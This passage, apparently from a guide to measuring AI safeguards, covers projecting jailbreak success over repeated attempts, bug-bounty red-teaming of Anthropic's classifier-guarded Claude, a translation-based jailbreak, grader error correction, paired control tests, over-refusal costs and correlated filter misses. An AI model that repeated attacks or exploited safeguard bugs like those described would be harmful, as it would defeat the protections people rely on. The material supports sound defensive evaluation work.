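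### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Repeating an attack takes less skill than adapting one, because a short program can do it. Testers can rarely make thousands of attempts on every request, and a simple way of estimating the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is to take the share of successes in, say, 100 attempts as the probability p for each request and calculate 1 − (1 − p)^1000. This estimate can be badly wrong for requests that rarely succeed. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. The tester would then estimate its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts as zero, when it is actually about 99%.

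Feng and colleagues avoid this by modelling how the probabilities vary from one request to another. They assume that these follow a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β). The same family of curves served as a prior earlier, where it described an analyst's beliefs about one failure rate. Here it describes real differences between requests, some of which nearly always fail while others often succeed. The tester runs every request the same number of times, counts the successes for each and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The expected share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is then

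1 − [Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

Under this model, if a request has failed j times in a row, the chance that it succeeds next time is α/(α + β + j). With Beta(0.2, 9.8), which has the same 2% average as systems A and B, a randomly chosen request has a 2% chance of success on the first attempt, 1% after ten failures, and 0.2% after 90. The chance falls because a long run of failures makes it more likely that the request is one that rarely succeeds, not because the control has grown stronger. In this distribution, about 43% of requests have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, and about 5% have more than a 1 in 10 chance.

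When N is large, the formula is close to

1 − C · N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

so α determines how fast the risk grows. With α = 0.2, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 63% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. At α = 1, it would leave about 10%.

| Attempts | System A | Beta(0.2, 9.8) | Half the requests impossible | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
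| 10 | 18% | 13% | 14% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 38% | 2% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 61% | 48% | 2% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 75% | 50% | 2% |

The exact formula gives 39%, and the large-N version gives 38%. Both figures lie between those for system A, where every request is equally vulnerable, and system B, where a few requests always succeed and the rest never do.

To check their method, Feng and colleagues ran 159 harmful requests 10,000 times each, for every combination of three attacks, two models and two graders. They then pretended to have only 100 runs per request and predicted the success rate over 1,000. In practice they didn't use the formula alone. They started from the observed any-of-100 rate and used α only to project it forward:

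1 − (1 − observed rate) · (100/1,000)^α

These predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. In one of the harder combinations, the true rate was 92.6%, the shortcut gave 77.2% and the new method gave 89.4%. The new method's largest average error for any combination was about six points.

### Where the fit can fail

The table's fourth column shows the most serious problem. Half of its requests can never succeed, and the other half follow a different Beta distribution, Beta(0.8, 19.2). Its success rates are almost identical to those in the third column up to 100 attempts, but 25 points lower at 10,000. An ordinary Beta distribution has no impossible requests, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues offer a version that adds a share of impossible requests, but a tester with 100 runs per request may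 struggle to estimate that share, because an impossible request and a very difficult one both show no successes.

By the paper's own criteria, the Beta distribution fitted nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, either the evidence against the fit was borderline or too many requests had success rates near 0% or 100%. The predictions for those combinations were still fairly accurate, which suggests that the method tolerates some misfit. When the method was wrong, however, it more often underestimated the attacker's success, which is the worse error for a safety claim.

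The model also assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, a person learns from each refusal, which raises the chance of success, and a provider may suspend the account after the tenth, which lowers it. The method also can't predict how often a control will fail if it has blocked every attempt so far, because zero successes on every request fit any distribution with a low enough average. Feng and colleagues tested the method on two small models, against which attacks succeed fairly often. It could help predict the results of 1,000 attempts on such a system from 100, but there is no evidence yet that it works for a safeguard that fails a few times in a million.

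### What a failed search shows

For safeguards that strong, developers mostly rely on evidence from people who try to bypass them and fail. Sharma and colleagues describe one such test in unusual detail. Through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for security flaws, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Each participant received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on the great majority of questions in a field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report.

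None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports got more than six answers by that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as such a model would give, no report got more than five.

How much this proves depends on the conditions of the search:

- **Time.** Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours of effort, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They worked this out from usage logs and participants' own accounts of their hours, which may be too high.
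- **Access.** Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also learn which of their answers had passed and try once more. Real attackers would get less help.
- **Incentives.** Payment depended on reaching half the detail, so nobody had a financial reason to look for anything better.
- **The questions.** The hardest question yielded to four reports and the easiest to more than 30, so a different ten might have given a different result.
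- **The system.** It also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no commercial product could do.

The search did find one fault that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. An apparent universal jailbreak in one report exploited a software error that let Claude write up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had triggered a stop.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares the paper's title, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had lasted only five days, Anthropic could have reported that every attacker had failed.

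If participants spread their effort evenly over the week, they spent about 2,640 hours in the first five days without a complete success. The rule of three would have put the rate below one success per 880 hours, with 95% confidence, but the remaining 1,060 hours produced four successes, or one per 265 hours. The rule assumes a constant chance of success in every hour, but attackers build on what they have learned, and many may be close to succeeding at the same time. Anthropic had also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day.

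Counting people instead of hours doesn't solve the problem. If the 183 active participants in the earlier programme had been a random sample of likely attackers, their failure would show that fewer than 1.6% of attackers would succeed. In the public test, 1.2% of participants got through all the questions, which is within that limit. But a low success rate is little reassurance, because the first person to succeed can share the method with everyone else.

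Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. In their simplified model, a dangerous process has many steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. Someone who needed ten detailed answers would have a 0.6% chance of getting them all. This assumes that the steps are independent, which they wouldn't be under a universal jailbreak, because the approach that answers one question also answers the rest. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, and it shouldn't be treated as more than that.

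### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the same kind of search for four systems, from a version of the original design to the one Anthropic developed for production use. They count "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that get at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions. The final column below adds 95% intervals calculated from their counts.

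| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | 95% interval per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The production version may be the most robust of the four, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, but all four intervals overlap. If the original and production systems were equally vulnerable per attempt, a result at least this favourable to the production version would occur about 15% of the time. One more discovery would have doubled the production version's rate to 10 per million. This version is certainly more practical, since it refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

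Even these intervals are too narrow, because one person may send thousands of related messages while developing a single attack. The searches also differed in their conditions, since the systems guarded different versions of Claude and Anthropic changed the questions and payments over time.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours. The earlier two-stage version had passed the same test, since no attack submitted to its bounty programme got the model to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result accurately reflected what its participants could do but did not predict the success of better-equipped attackers.

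A team testing the opioid control could avoid that misunderstanding by describing the search in its claim. It might report that eight paid testers, two of them pharmacists, spent 20 hours each over two weeks, could see which messages the filter had blocked, used no automated tools, and stopped on a date fixed in advance. It would also report that they found no wording that worked on more than three of ten requests. A hospital could then ask whether the people likely to attack its service have more time, better tools or stronger reasons to keep trying.

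## How do grading errors change the result?

Every failure rate depends on a person or a model labeling each reply as safe or dangerous. The claim about the opioid control, for example, depends on which replies were counted as coaching. When a control rarely fails, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the actual failures.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags as failures. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. A share θ of the replies are dangerous, and the grader flags s of those. The remaining 1 − θ are safe, and it flags f of those. Adding the two groups gives

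observed failure rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the advice assistant gives a dangerous reply in 0.5% of emergencies. A model with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate grades 10,000 of the assistant's replies.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe replies | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All replies | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The observed failure rate is 2.44%, almost five times the true rate of 0.5%, and about four in five flags are false. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the grader grades 98% of the replies correctly, while one that passed everything would be correct on 99.5%. The observed rate also changes little when the system improves. If the developers halved the true rate to 0.25%, the observed rate would fall only to 2.22%.

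On a difficult test set, a grader can understate the failure rate instead. This grader overstates true rates below about 17% and understates higher ones, because missed failures outnumber false alarms above that point. If the true rate on an adversarial set were 40%, the grader would report 37.2%.

Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe many false alarms at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its model graders flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. On a set of invented cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags were real. The company rewrote its grading instructions to ignore borderline faults, chose a model for each grader, and for most graders counted a failure only if several runs in a row agreed. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were real.

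The unanimity rule suits a company whose analysts have limited time, but it can reduce sensitivity. If each run had an independent 90% chance of catching a failure, all five runs would catch it only 59% of the time. MagicSchool checked for this with invented severe failures, and its graders caught every one. The grader with the fewest of these cases had only 12, so its perfect score is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 73.5%. The cases were also deliberately unambiguous, so they are weak evidence of how well the graders catch subtler failures.

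### Correcting the rate

A team that knows the grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true failure rate:

θ = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 0.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. The paper defines sensitivity as the share of *correct* answers that a grader recognises, so anyone using its formulas to count failures needs to swap the symbols for sensitivity and specificity.

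In practice, the team has to estimate s and f from a calibration set, which is a set of replies that both experts and the model have graded. Lee and colleagues' interval includes the uncertainty in these estimates. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)

where p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of replies graded only by the model, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of dangerous and safe replies in the calibration set.

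Suppose the grader caught 180 of the 200 dangerous replies in the calibration set and wrongly flagged 10 of the 500 safe ones, so s is estimated at 90% and f at 2%. Treating these estimates as exact would give a 95% interval for the true failure rate of about 0.2% to 0.8%. Including their uncertainty would widen the interval to between zero and 1.9%.

Nearly all of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Ten false alarms in 500 safe replies are compatible with any rate from about 1% to 3.6%, and a rate of 2.44% would explain every flag without a single real failure. Narrowing that range would require more expert-checked safe replies, no matter how many more replies the model graded.

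The same problem affects a pass-or-fail decision. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether a true failure rate is below a limit when the grader is imperfect. The method calculates the flag rate the grader would produce at that limit, then sets the passing threshold lower to allow for uncertainty. For a limit of 1%, this grader would flag 2.88% of replies, and with the calibration set above, the threshold would be 1.8%. A perfectly safe assistant would usually fail that test, because the grader would wrongly flag about 2% of its replies. With 5,000 safe replies in the calibration set, the threshold would be 2.46%, and the assistant being tested, with a flag rate of 2.44%, would just pass.

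### When the grader flags nothing

Missed failures matter most when a test finds no failures. If a grader flags none of 500 replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of failures the grader would catch. The bound on the rate of all failures is about 0.6% divided by the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of failures it catches. For a grader that catches 60% of failures, that bound is about 1%.

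The grader's sensitivity is also uncertain. If it caught 18 of 20 known failures, its true sensitivity might be as low as 68%. Allowing for both uncertainties, with 95% confidence overall, raises the bound from 0.6% to about 1.1%.

A grader's sensitivity may be zero for some kinds of failure. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in records of AI agents working in MedAgentBench, a benchmark that simulates a hospital record system. In 38 of the altered records, the agent ordered treatment without first checking the patient's laboratory results. The benchmark's original grader passed all 38. A clean result from that grader would give no information about how often the agent skips such checks, no matter how many cases a team ran.

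A result with no flagged replies can also be suspicious. A grader with a 2% false-alarm rate should flag about ten of 500 safe replies, and its chance of flagging none is about 1 in 24,000. If it flagged none, either the grader has changed since it was calibrated or the new replies are easier to grade than those used for calibration.

### One grader, two systems

Using the same grader to compare two products doesn't necessarily cancel out its errors. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, systems X and Y are equally vulnerable to attack, with a true attack success rate of 0.5. The grader correctly grades 80% of the responses from each system, yet the measured attack success rate is 0.46 for X and 0.60 for Y.

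Those figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the successful attacks on system X, with 16% false alarms, and 90% of those on system Y, with 30% false alarms. If the team measured the grader's errors on system X and used them to correct the result for system Y, the corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), or 73%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 60%.

Graders can make more errors on one system's outputs than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Garcia and colleagues report that model graders can also favour longer answers or those written by the same model. The hospital-summary checker matched the reference verdict on 93% of model-written sentences but only 67% of those written by people. A comparison between an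 AI system and doctors could therefore depend on how accurately the grader assesses each one's writing.

Grading error rates can also depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A grader that counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave the attack an average success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. A language model following detailed instructions gave it 2.7%, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The phrase-matching grader was plainly wrong here, but disagreement between graders doesn't by itself show which one is right.

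Repeated attempts increase the effect of false alarms. If a grader had an independent 2% chance of flagging each safe response, a system that never failed would have a measured any-of-100 failure rate of 87%, as high as system A's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows on real data that correcting for grading errors can make a comparison less accurate. Two small models answered biology questions from a standard benchmark, and Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. According to one model grader, Gemma was 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

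The grader could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, s − f, was only about 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Because the correction divides by s − f, a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for every system, but cautions that systems with similar values may still need different corrections. Systems X and Y, for example, need different corrections even though s − f is 0.6 for both. A report therefore needs to give the sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately for each system and type of attack.

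### Checking the grader against experts

To measure both error rates, experts have to read some of the replies that the grader passed. Reading only the flagged replies would reveal the 199 false alarms in the earlier example but none of the five missed failures. The simplest design is to have experts read a random sample of all the replies from the system under test.

A random sample is good for measuring false alarms but poor for measuring sensitivity, because it contains few real failures. A sample of 1,000 replies would contain about five, and a grader that caught all five might still have a sensitivity of only 48%. The team therefore needs more failures from other sources, such as adversarial tests or correct replies with errors planted in them. It should report sensitivity separately for each source, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

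The experts should be independent of the developer and should grade alone, without seeing the model's verdict or one another's. Garcia and colleagues recommend blinding, randomisation and structured assessments because experts have their own biases. The same arithmetic applies to people. A doctor who wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies would find about ten false failures in that sample of 1,000, twice the number of real failures.

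Lee and colleagues treat the experts' verdict as the truth and assume that some fixed procedure has settled any disagreements. Their interval leaves out the uncertainty from these disagreements, so the team should show it separately. Suppose two doctors both flag four of the 1,000 replies, and eight more replies get a flag from only one of them. The failure rate is 0.4% if a failure requires both flags and 1.2% if one is enough. A third doctor can break the ties, but clarifying the criterion may be better. Perhaps the doctors disagree about whether "see a doctor today" is safe advice for a suspected stroke, and until someone decides, the grader's accuracy has no clear meaning either.

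The team also has to repeat the check whenever the grader changes. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to one grading model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not got worse.

### Combining expert and model grades

Prediction-powered inference uses the expert-graded sample to correct the model's grades without estimating sensitivity or false alarms. Its estimate is

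expert failure rate + λ × (model's flag rate on the large set − model's flag rate on the expert-graded sample)

The basic method sets λ, the weight given to the model's grades, to 1. Suppose experts find failures in 0.6% of a random sample of 1,000 replies, and the model flags 2.7% of that sample and 2.44% of 10,000 other replies. The sample seems to contain slightly more failures than usual, so the method subtracts the difference of 0.26 percentage points from the experts' figure, giving 0.34%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor grader gets less weight.

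*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples the basic method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. But when failures are rare, both can be less precise than using the expert grades alone. The table applies the papers' variance formulas to the running example, with a true failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 randomly chosen replies graded by experts and 10,000 graded only by the model.

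| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.54 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.47 |
| Expert grades alone | 0.22 |
| PPI++ (λ about 0.17) | 0.21 |

The model's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. Even with the best λ, its 10,000 grades improve the estimate only about as much as 170 extra expert grades would. Because the expert sample has about five failures, these figures are rough, and a real team would have trouble estimating λ.

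Lee and colleagues also found cases where expert grades alone would be more precise. They tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. With the same number of human grades, none would have given a more precise estimate than human grading alone, even with the Rogan-Gladen correction. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to improve on human grading alone. A model grader helps most when it rarely makes mistakes and failures are common, but a good safety control should make failures rare.

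The choice of correction also depends on how the team chose the expert-graded replies. Prediction-powered inference requires them to be a random sample of the system's output. Lee and colleagues show that if the sample contains extra failures, the estimate is biased unless the method accounts for them. The Rogan-Gladen correction can be used with extra failures, but it requires the grader's error rates to be the same in the expert-graded replies as in the rest.

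When failures are rare, it is better to use the model to choose which replies the experts read. In the running example, they could read all 244 flagged replies and a random 1,000 of the 9,756 that passed. They would find 45 failures among the flagged replies and, more likely than not, none among the others. If they found none in the 1,000, at most about 0.3% of the passed replies would be failures, or 29 in all. The 10,000 replies would therefore contain between 45 and 74 failures, a rate of 0.45% to 0.74%. Chance variation in which 10,000 replies the team collected would widen that range a little. As with the oversampled emergencies, the two groups need different weights, and dividing 45 by 1,244 would wrongly give 3.6%. If the experts had instead read 1,244 replies at random, they would have found about six failures, which gives an interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.05%.

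### Should a model grade clinical safety?

The main argument for model graders is scale. Doctors can't read every reply, and Garcia and colleagues point out that model grading can continue after release and reveal a decline sooner than occasional studies would. They also see an advantage in applying the same criteria across a large dataset. On some tasks, models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. When one fine-tuned model counted errors in radiology reports, its correlation with a panel of six readers was 0.75, and the readers' own correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

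But a grader can make the same errors consistently, and adding more models may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts that one automated grader gave on HealthBench. Three language models repeated those errors 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% baseline, so a majority vote would leave many of them in place. The direction of the errors also matters. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the three best small models it tested as graders made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. Those tests covered mathematics and general reasoning, and the proportion would change with the mix of right and wrong answers.

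The information a grader receives may matter more than its capability. In Ghafouri's experiment, six models that received only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records as faulty, and couldn't distinguish them from records with real errors. When the models also received the agent's actions and the hospital system's responses, false alarms fell to between 6% and 8%, but the models missed 3% to 8% of the most serious errors. That second range is based on only 12 planted errors, and clinicians had not reviewed the severity ratings. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only one to miss dangerous overdoses.

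Together, the models and a rule-based checker caught 97% of the planted errors. The same kind of checker had also helped select the correct records, so the experiment can't show how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary use. Still, rules are a sensible choice for anything a program can look up, such as whether a laboratory check came before an order.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports using models alongside human graders, but not in place of them. For the advice assistant, a model could grade every conversation and alert the team to sudden changes, even with many false alarms. But doctors need to read the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest to support a claim that fewer than 1% of emergencies get a dangerous reply.

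## How does one show that the control reduced the risk?

With reliable grades, the team can say how often the assistant fails with the control on. To show that the control prevents failures, the team also has to test the same assistant with the control off, because it might pass nearly as many cases that way.

### The same cases, with the control on and off

Suppose the team runs each of the 500 emergency cases once with the control and once without it.

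| | Fails with control | Passes with control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without control | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Passes without control | 4 | 436 | 440 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The control appears to have removed 54 failures and caused four new ones. The failure rate fell from 12% to 2%.

If the team had used different cases for the two conditions, one set might have been easier. Chen and colleagues at the FDA give this reason for testing a device and its comparator on the same patients. They also describe reader studies, in which doctors do a task with and without the software.

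Everything except the control has to stay the same, including the model version, which is hard to ensure when another company runs the model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested the latest Claude Opus for 112 batches of test cases and got an older version in 50 of them. For 36 of those, the only sign of the older version was a field recorded with each call. The team should log that field and run the tests with and without the control in random order, so that any change affects both conditions. Graders shouldn't know which condition produced a reply, although a fixed instruction to call an ambulance will often reveal it.

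The comparison also has to separate the control's effect from the effects of anything introduced with it. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) examines systems in which a second model revises the first model's answer. In one pairing, tested on a set of difficult science questions, the first model got 33.3% right, and 87.4% of the revised answers were right. But the second model got 89.9% right when it solved the questions from scratch, so the gain came from using a better model, not from revision. If the assistant's control is a stronger model that reviews each reply, the team needs a third condition in which the stronger model answers alone.

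### The paired difference and McNemar's test

To find the uncertainty in the 10-point reduction, give each case a score of 1 if the control removed a failure, −1 if a new failure appeared and 0 if the result didn't change. With b failures removed, c new ones and n cases, the average score is (b − c)/n, which is the reduction in the failure rate. Squaring the scores turns every changed case into a 1, so their variance is (b + c)/n − [(b − c)/n]². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

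√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Here that is √(58 − 5)/500, or about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 7.1 to 12.9 points.

An unpaired formula, which treats the two sets of cases as unrelated, would give an interval of 6.9 to 13.1 points. This is only slightly wider than the paired interval because the two conditions had only six failures in common. Pairing helps more when the two systems fail on many of the same cases. If an old filter failed on 60 cases and a new one on 45, with 44 failures in common, the paired interval for the improvement would be 1.4 to 4.6 points and the unpaired interval −0.8 to 6.8. Only the paired interval excludes zero, which would show that the new filter is better. Miller calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" because it requires no extra runs.

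One can use McNemar's test, published in 1947, to check whether the control could have had no overall effect. The 442 cases with the same result in both conditions don't help answer this. If the control had no such effect, each of the other 58 would be equally likely to be a new failure or a removed one, like a fair coin toss. The chance of four or fewer new failures would then be between one and two in a trillion. This probability is a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. McNemar's original version uses (b − c)²/(b + c), here 43, which approximately follows a known distribution when there is no effect.

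Small improvements to an already good control need larger tests. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to single pass-or-fail runs, gives

n = 7.85 × (share of cases that change − difference²) / difference²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Suppose a new version would cut the failure rate from 2% to 1% by fixing 1.2% of cases and breaking 0.2%. The team would need about 1,100 cases.

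### Did the control cause the four new failures?

A control can cause new failures. For example, a filter tuned to heart attacks might replace a correct reply about sepsis with a milder standard text. But a new failure can also be due to chance, because the same case can pass in one run and fail in the next. If 40 of the 500 cases each had a 10% chance of failing in any run, with or without the control, about four would appear to be failures the control removed and about four to be failures it caused.

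Rerunning a model with nothing changed shows how common such changes are. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small open model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions at temperature zero. The score moved by 0.02 percentage points, but 1.3% of the individual results changed. At that rate, six or seven results would change in a test of 500 cases. Results would probably change less often in a system that rarely fails, and more often at a higher temperature. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a much smaller retest, in which Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 deliberately flawed items the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18.

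The team can settle the matter by rerunning each of the four cases, perhaps 20 times with the control and 20 times without it. The original runs don't count because the team chose these cases for having failed in them. Suppose one case then fails six times with the control and never without it. If the control made no difference, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about 1%. A doctor could read the six failed replies to see what the control had done.

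Running the whole set several times also makes the main comparison more precise. For each of the 500 cases, the team averages the results in each condition and takes the difference between the two averages, then calculates the standard error from the 500 differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions, running both systems ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test would reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

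### What the control costs

So far the test has counted only dangerous replies to emergencies. The control may also make the system refuse harmless questions, take longer over every answer or send people to hospital unnecessarily.

Suppose the control raises needless emergency referrals from 1% to 3% of routine conversations. If 1 conversation in 100 is an emergency, then in 100,000 conversations the control prevents 100 dangerous replies and adds 1,980 needless referrals, about 20 for each dangerous reply prevented. If 1 in 10 dangerous replies leads to an injury, as in the earlier example, that is about 200 needless referrals per injury avoided. Doctors and health services have to judge whether that is worthwhile, and they need the team to report both the dangerous replies prevented and the needless referrals added.

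How often a model refuses harmless requests is a poor predictor of how often it complies with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two rates. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. The corresponding rates for a small Qwen model were 0.8% and 0.16%.

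That comparison between models doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares a model before and after safety training, using harmless requests that look risky. Ordinary safety training raised full refusals from 26.2% to 39.9%. The paper's own method raised them only to 30.1%, but it also produced many partial refusals. Full and partial refusals together came to 40.9% with ordinary training and 39.8% with the new method, so most of the new method's advantage depends on whether a partial refusal is useful. The plan for a medical test should specify how to count a reply that withholds half of what the user asked for.

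The wording of the routine questions also matters. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that most tests of needless refusals treat each prompt separately, so they can't show whether rewording a prompt without changing its meaning would turn an answer into a refusal. According to *Safe responses matter* (2026), filters refuse too much because they classify the user's message without taking into account what the model would answer. Such a filter might block "My father died of a heart attack, so how can I lower my cholesterol?" The team should deliberately write routine questions of this kind and report the results separately from those for a representative sample.

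A safety control can create risk by delaying replies. If it sends doubtful replies to a nurse for review, correct advice for someone having a stroke may arrive 40 minutes late. The team should set a time limit, count later replies as failures, and report response times for the slowest 1% of replies as well as the average.

### The control that refuses everything

A control that answered every message with "Call an ambulance now" would pass all 500 emergency cases, and the upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 0.6%. No control could score better on this test, but this one would be useless as a product. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) makes the same point about a control that decides whether an AI agent has finished a task. A rule that never lets the agent stop produces no unsafe completions, so the paper separately reports how often each rule keeps an agent working unnecessarily.

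Acceptance therefore needs a criterion for usefulness as well. The control will usually make the assistant somewhat less useful, so the team sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will accept, and requires the whole confidence interval for the loss to be below that margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points. Of 2,000 routine questions, the assistant answers 1,880 usefully without the control and 1,860 with it, because 50 questions lose a useful answer and 30 gain one. The loss is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.9, so the control meets the criterion.

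With 500 questions and the same rates, the interval would run from −0.75 to 2.75 points. Because the interval includes zero, the team could truthfully report "no significant loss of usefulness", even though the interval also includes losses larger than the margin. Non-inferiority is the better requirement because it is hard to show with a small test, whereas a finding of no significant harm is easy to get.

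### Two filters that each miss 5%

Developers often put several controls in a row, so that one catches what another misses. If two filters each miss 5% of dangerous messages and their misses are independent, together they miss 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. If they miss the same messages, together they miss 5%, and the second filter adds nothing. For two filters with the same miss rate m, the joint miss rate is

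m² + φ · m(1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide.

Yang measured this with 560 actions by AI agents that a control should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also paired one of those judges with a set of 174 text-matching rules that missed 13.4% alone. In that pairing, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Across all six pairs of judges, the median correlation between misses was 0.43 when Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss. With that correlation, if two filters each missed 5%, 2.3% would get past both, about nine times the 0.25% expected under independence.

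Independently written programs can fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone, a problem older than language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also cites a recent study in which a majority vote among five programs written by different models gave less than half the reliability gain expected under independence.

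Using controls that work in different ways is a sensible response, and physical plants rely on it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, lists pressure relief, oxygen monitoring, ventilation and access control as barriers to the same accident that don't depend on the same measurement. It also warns that diversity doesn't guarantee independence. Yang couldn't establish independence even for the rules and judges. The test detected no correlation, but the intervals were too wide to rule out a substantial one, and nobody in the test was trying to evade both controls. On an unfamiliar set of actions, the rules alone missed 52.9%.

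A team should therefore test its layers together. In ordinary use, a message that the first filter blocks never reaches the second, so both filters must process every case during the test. The report should state how many dangerous messages both filters caught, how many only one caught, and how many both missed. Joint testing takes more cases than testing each filter separately and multiplying the miss rates. Showing that the joint miss rate is below 0.25% requires about 1,200 cases with no joint misses.

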